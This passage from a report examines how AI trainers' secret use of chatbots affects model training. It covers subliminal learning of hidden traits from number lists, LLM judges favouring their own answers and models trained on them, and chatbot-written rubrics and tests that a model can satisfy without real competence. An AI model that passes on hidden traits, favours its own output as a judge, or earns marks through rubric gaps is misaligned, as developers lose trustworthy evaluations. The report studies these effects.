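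Cloud and colleagues accordingly found that the effect largely required a shared base model. Later results mostly agree, although some researchers have found a much weaker effect between different models:

- *Between OLMo and Qwen models:* *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction for cats, dogs or tigers.
- *From Qwen to Llama:* *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes training on a million number lists from a cat-loving Qwen model. The Llama student then named cats in a few percent of its answers, and the Qwen student in 57 to 80%.
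- *Between two families of small models:* Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that 14% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, typically by 2.5 points. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% did in one family, typically by 35 points, and 86% did in the other, typically by 10 points.

Researchers also disagree about how fragile the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) tie it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original numbers unchanged and trains a small add-on. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they adjusted all the numbers, and it usually faded when the instructions at the start of a conversation differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues saw transfer when they adjusted all the numbers,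 but in a very small model.

This means the risk is low when trainers use one company's chatbot on another company's project. The risk is higher when an OpenAI contractor uses ChatGPT, because ChatGPT and the model being trained may share a base. Even then, ChatGPT would need a trait that the new model lacks, such as a habit that OpenAI has just trained out. In the experiments, the teacher model was deliberately given a strong preference and wrote every example, so an ordinary chatbot that contributes a fraction of the data should have a much smaller effect.

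A teacher model may also pass on useful skills. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher that was very good at counting letters in words. Training a student with the same base model on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions raised the student's letter-counting score by 17 points, and by 32 points in a second version of the experiment. A student with a different base model did not improve.

### The chatbot makers' terms

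A trainer who secretly uses a chatbot may break the chatbot maker's rules as well as the vendor's. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* forbid customers to use output to develop competing models. They also forbid "representing that Output was human-generated when it was not", so a contractor who submits ChatGPT's work as their own breaks the terms even on a project for OpenAI. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) ban using Claude to develop competing products, including by training AI models.

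Business customers may have a little more freedom. A version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* allows them to use output to train a model that mainly sorts or classifies data, provided they keep the model in-house, but still forbids them to train a rival chatbot.

These terms bind the person with the chatbot account. A developer that unknowingly buys the text hasn't agreed to them for that account, but it may still train on a competitor's output, which its lawyers might never have allowed.

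### Ratings and rubrics

Developers buy ratings to find out what people prefer. If raters copy a chatbot's choices, the reward model learns to predict those choices instead of people's preferences.

In the salty-soup example, honest raters preferred the plain advice, reply B, 88% of the time, which gave it a lead of about 2. Suppose a popular chatbot always prefers the chef's reminiscence, and 30% of raters copy it. The share of ratings that favour B becomes:

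0.70 × 0.88 + 0.30 × 0 = 0.616

B's lead falls to about 0.5. If more than 43% of raters copy the chatbot, the reminiscence wins. Close decisions are much easier to reverse. If only 60% of honest raters prefer B, one copier in every six raters is enough to reverse the result. Copied ratings therefore do the most damage on questions of taste, where developers also have the most reason to ask people.

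#### Whether chatbots favour their own kind

A chatbot may prefer its own writing. As *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) explains, early studies had trouble showing this because a model that always prefers its own answers may have written better ones. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) deals with this problem by comparing judges. Eight models answered medical questions, and each then ranked all eight answers. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. All eight favoured their own answers, including the models that wrote the weakest ones.

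*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), a larger comparison of 20 models, found no such uniform pattern. Eight models favoured their own work, nine marked it down and three did neither. A developer therefore can't correct for the bias in ratings copied from a chatbot without knowing which chatbot the raters used.

On Project Lily, every reply comes from ChatGPT, so a rater who consulted ChatGPT couldn't favour one company's replies over another's. But if ChatGPT gives higher ratings to the replies most like its usual output, she would be rewarding the flattery and stock phrases that OpenAI hired her to mark down.

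#### Favouring a model's students

Li and colleagues studied whether LLM judges also favour models trained on the judges' own output, a bias they call preference leakage. GPT-4o and Gemini each compared answers from two versions of the same small model, one trained on GPT-4o's answers and the other on Gemini's. The score measures by what percentage a judge's win rate for its own student, the version trained on its answers, exceeds the average of both judges' win rates for that student. For example, if GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives that student 40%, GPT-4o's figure is 20% higher than the 50% average.

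The score for this pair was 24% with one small model and 28% with the other. For Gemini and Llama it was 16% and 22%, but for GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero. The bias was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as maths, and stronger on writing and programming. When the researchers had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9%, so the judges were apparently responding more to tone and rhythm than to content.

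Li and colleagues report two further results that bear directly on AI trainers. When they replaced some of the chatbot's answers with human-written ones, they found that the bias rose steadily with the chatbot's share, with no threshold below which it disappeared. They also trained a model on human-written answers first and then on the chatbot's ratings. Its bias score was 5%, compared with 24% for a model trained on the chatbot's answers.

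Ratings thus seem to pass on much less of a chatbot's style than written examples do. This doesn't show that copied ratings are less harmful overall, because the score measures only how much a related judge favours the model. A model could learn the wrong preferences from a chatbot without starting to sound like it.

#### Missing criteria

A mistake in a rubric affects every attempt that the developer grades with it. Suppose a consultant writes a rubric for the task about the fictional mining company that wants to move into data centres. From experience, she would give a point for checking whether the local grid can supply enough power. If a chatbot wrote the rubric, it might give points for a clear structure, a balanced tone and a list of risks, and leave out the grid.

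A model can then earn full marks without mentioning electricity. Since training reinforces whatever earns points, thousands of attempts would improve the structure and tone of its answers but wouldn't teach it to mention electricity. A reviewer may not notice the gap, because every criterion on the list is sensible.

### Test questions

When developers test models on chatbot-made questions, the models may be exactly as good as before, but their scores mean less.

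Chatbots tend to write questions that chatbots can answer, so a test they write may be too easy. The reference answers may also be wrong in ways that favour some models over others. Suppose a chatbot writes a test of 100 questions and gets ten of the reference answers wrong. Model A answers every question correctly and scores 90. Model B learned from the same chatbot. It correctly answers 84 of the 90 questions whose reference answers are right, and repeats the chatbot's mistake on eight of the other ten. It therefore scores 92, and the developer releases it even though A is better.

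The problem is worse if chatbots contributed to both the training data and the test. A developer normally notices bad training data because the model does badly on a good test. If the same chatbot supplied both, the model's mistakes match the reference answers, and the scores go up.

Li and colleagues found something similar with an LLM as the judge. They compared two public rankings of chatbots, one based on people's votes and one on GPT-4's verdicts. The Vicuna models, which were trained on ChatGPT conversations, placed an average of 1.33 places higher in GPT-4's ranking than in the people's, and GPT-4 itself placed one higher. The differences are small and involve only a few models, but they show that a released family of models ranked higher with GPT-4 as the judge than with human voters.

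### The case for machine-made data

Developers do much of this training on chatbot-made data deliberately. They train small models on the output of large ones because it is cheap and works well, and they also use models to rate answers. In 2022 Anthropic described Constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares pairs of answers against written principles, and its choices replace human ratings of which answer is less harmful. Since developers pay for this kind of data themselves, it may not be obvious why it is a concern when a trainer supplies it.

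There is also good evidence that LLMs match or beat crowd workers at some tasks. For *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) hired 415 Mechanical Turk workers to label 3,177 pieces of text from scientific abstracts as background, purpose, method, finding or other. They followed good practice, with a qualifying test, regular checks and 20 labels per piece from each of two versions of the task. The workers' combined labels were at best 81.5% correct, while GPT-4 alone got 83.6%.

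The political science comparison by Nakamura and colleagues, in which LLMs beat crowd workers, tested much newer models. From each of the 14 studies, the team took one yes-or-no question, such as whether a text was about gun control, and 100 randomly chosen texts. The three researchers and 13 LLMs answered using the same written instructions, and the researchers didn't discuss difficult cases. The team measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

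| Studies | Agreement between researchers | Agreement between recent LLMs and researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Seven where the researchers agreed more | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven where the researchers agreed less | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The table leaves out Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did worse. The other 12 models did about as well as the researchers and had trouble with the same texts. In the first seven studies, models matched a researcher's answer 89% of the time when the other two researchers agreed with each other, but 66% when they didn't.

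Unclear instructions caused part of the disagreement. When the team rewrote the instructions for one study, agreement between the researchers rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several LLMs reached between 0.54 and 0.64.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that there is little reason to prefer careful human labels on quality alone. That seems right for yes-or-no questions with written rules. Their results don't extend as easily to much of what AI trainers do, because nobody in the study had to invent a case file or decide which of two pleasant replies to a user was better. The three researchers were political scientists, but they weren't specialists in all 14 topics and had no training on the task, so a practised team might have agreed more. Nakamura's team also wrote the instructions with help from GPT-5.5, which could have made them easier for LLMs to follow.

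### What secrecy changes

The usual reply is that developers choose, record and filter the machine-made data they use on purpose, but when a trainer secretly uses a chatbot, they can do none of this and pay as much as they would for human work. Some parts of this reply are stronger than others.

A developer can *choose* the best model for a task and write careful instructions, while a trainer uses whatever chatbot she has. This difference matters less if her chatbot is better than the model in training, because her examples could then improve that model, whether or not anyone knows where they came from.

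*Filtering* is not a clear difference either. Vendors' reviewers reject some chatbot work, and developers' own filters can fail. Gisler and colleagues kept only paraphrases that scored above 0.95 out of 1 for faithfulness, and the preference for dolphins still got through. Still, a developer that knows a text is machine-made can look for the mistakes chatbots make, while a reviewer who expects careless human work may look for different ones.

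Recording which chatbot produced the data makes a much bigger difference. A developer that knows GPT-4o wrote part of its data can choose a judge from another company. It can also test GPT-4o directly for traits it doesn't want. Gisler and colleagues suggest this because inspecting the text isn't enough. Li and colleagues reduced one measure of a judge's bias from 17.8 to 7.3 by adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples, but they knew which models were related to the judge. A developer doesn't have that information when trainers use chatbots secretly.

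Without a record, the developer also loses the benefit of a second opinion. When He and colleagues combined GPT-4's labels with the crowd's, the best method got 87.5% right, compared with 83.6% for GPT-4 alone, or about a quarter fewer errors. The workers were better at recognising findings, and GPT-4 was better at everything else. If the workers had all copied GPT-4, combining the labels would have left accuracy at 83.6%, and the developer would have thought that 20 people agreed with GPT-4.

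Raters who secretly use the same chatbot would also undermine the method that Nakamura and colleagues recommend for finding unclear instructions, which is to look at the texts where annotators or models disagree. These raters agree on those texts, so the developer sees no reason to improve the instructions.

*Price* is the simplest part of the reply and probably the strongest. Katya's advertisement offered $45 an hour, so a three-hour task costs at least $135. The developer could have got a chatbot's answer itself for a tiny fraction of that. If chatbots do 30% of such tasks, the developer pays about $193 for each one done by a person. This is a loss even if the chatbot's work is just as good, because the developer was paying for something it couldn't generate itself.

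Secret use is therefore not always worse for the model than deliberate use, since the text may be identical. But when the use is secret, the developer reliably loses money and the knowledge it would need to use the text well.

### Which tasks lose the most

The loss is greatest in tasks where a person was supposed to supply knowledge or judgement that models lack, and smallest where somebody can check the result. None of these studies compares all the tasks directly, so the order in the table is a judgement based on how developers use each kind of work.

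| Task | What the developer loses if a chatbot does it | Size of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Expert test questions, reference answers and rubrics | An independent standard for judging models | Largest |
| Ratings of tone, taste and other close decisions | The human preference it wanted to measure | Large |
| Case files and other specialist scenarios | Details from practice that aren't online | Large |
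| Ordinary example answers | Variety, and freedom from another model's habits | Moderate |
| Yes-or-no labels with clear rules | An independent second opinion | Small |
| Programs and sums that a computer can check | Mostly money | Smallest |

Tests and rubrics come first because developers use them to find faults in everything else. A poor test can hide thousands of poor example answers that a good test could catch.

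The order can change with the details. A trainer who has a chatbot draft a case file and then corrects it using 20 years of nursing experience may deliver most of what the developer wanted. A label with clear rules may matter a lot if it determines whether a chatbot refuses a dangerous request. Translations could go anywhere from the second row to the fifth, depending on whether the developer wants natural Swahili or only the meaning of a comment.

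### Whether any released model is worse for it

None of these studies shows that a released model got worse because AI trainers secretly used chatbots. The Vicuna result comes closest to a real product, but it shows that a judge overrated the models, whose developers had openly used ChatGPT's answers. Scale AI's documents show that chatbot text reached the company during a project for Google, but they don't show that the text reached Google or changed a model.

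The experiments show that each step can happen. Models take on the style of the chatbot that wrote their examples, sometimes along with traits that nobody can see in the text, and LLM judges can favour the result. But the researchers mostly used small models and trained them only on one chatbot's output. A commercial model learns from many sources and goes through several stages of training, which could weaken or correct the effect.

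A developer could measure the effect on its own models. It would take the examples that a good detector flags in one project, pay people to redo them under supervision, and fine-tune two copies of the same model, one on the original set and one on the repaired set. People who don't know which copy is which would then compare the answers, since an LLM judge might favour the copy that learned from a chatbot. If the two copies did equally well, the developer would have wasted some money but probably not harmed its model.
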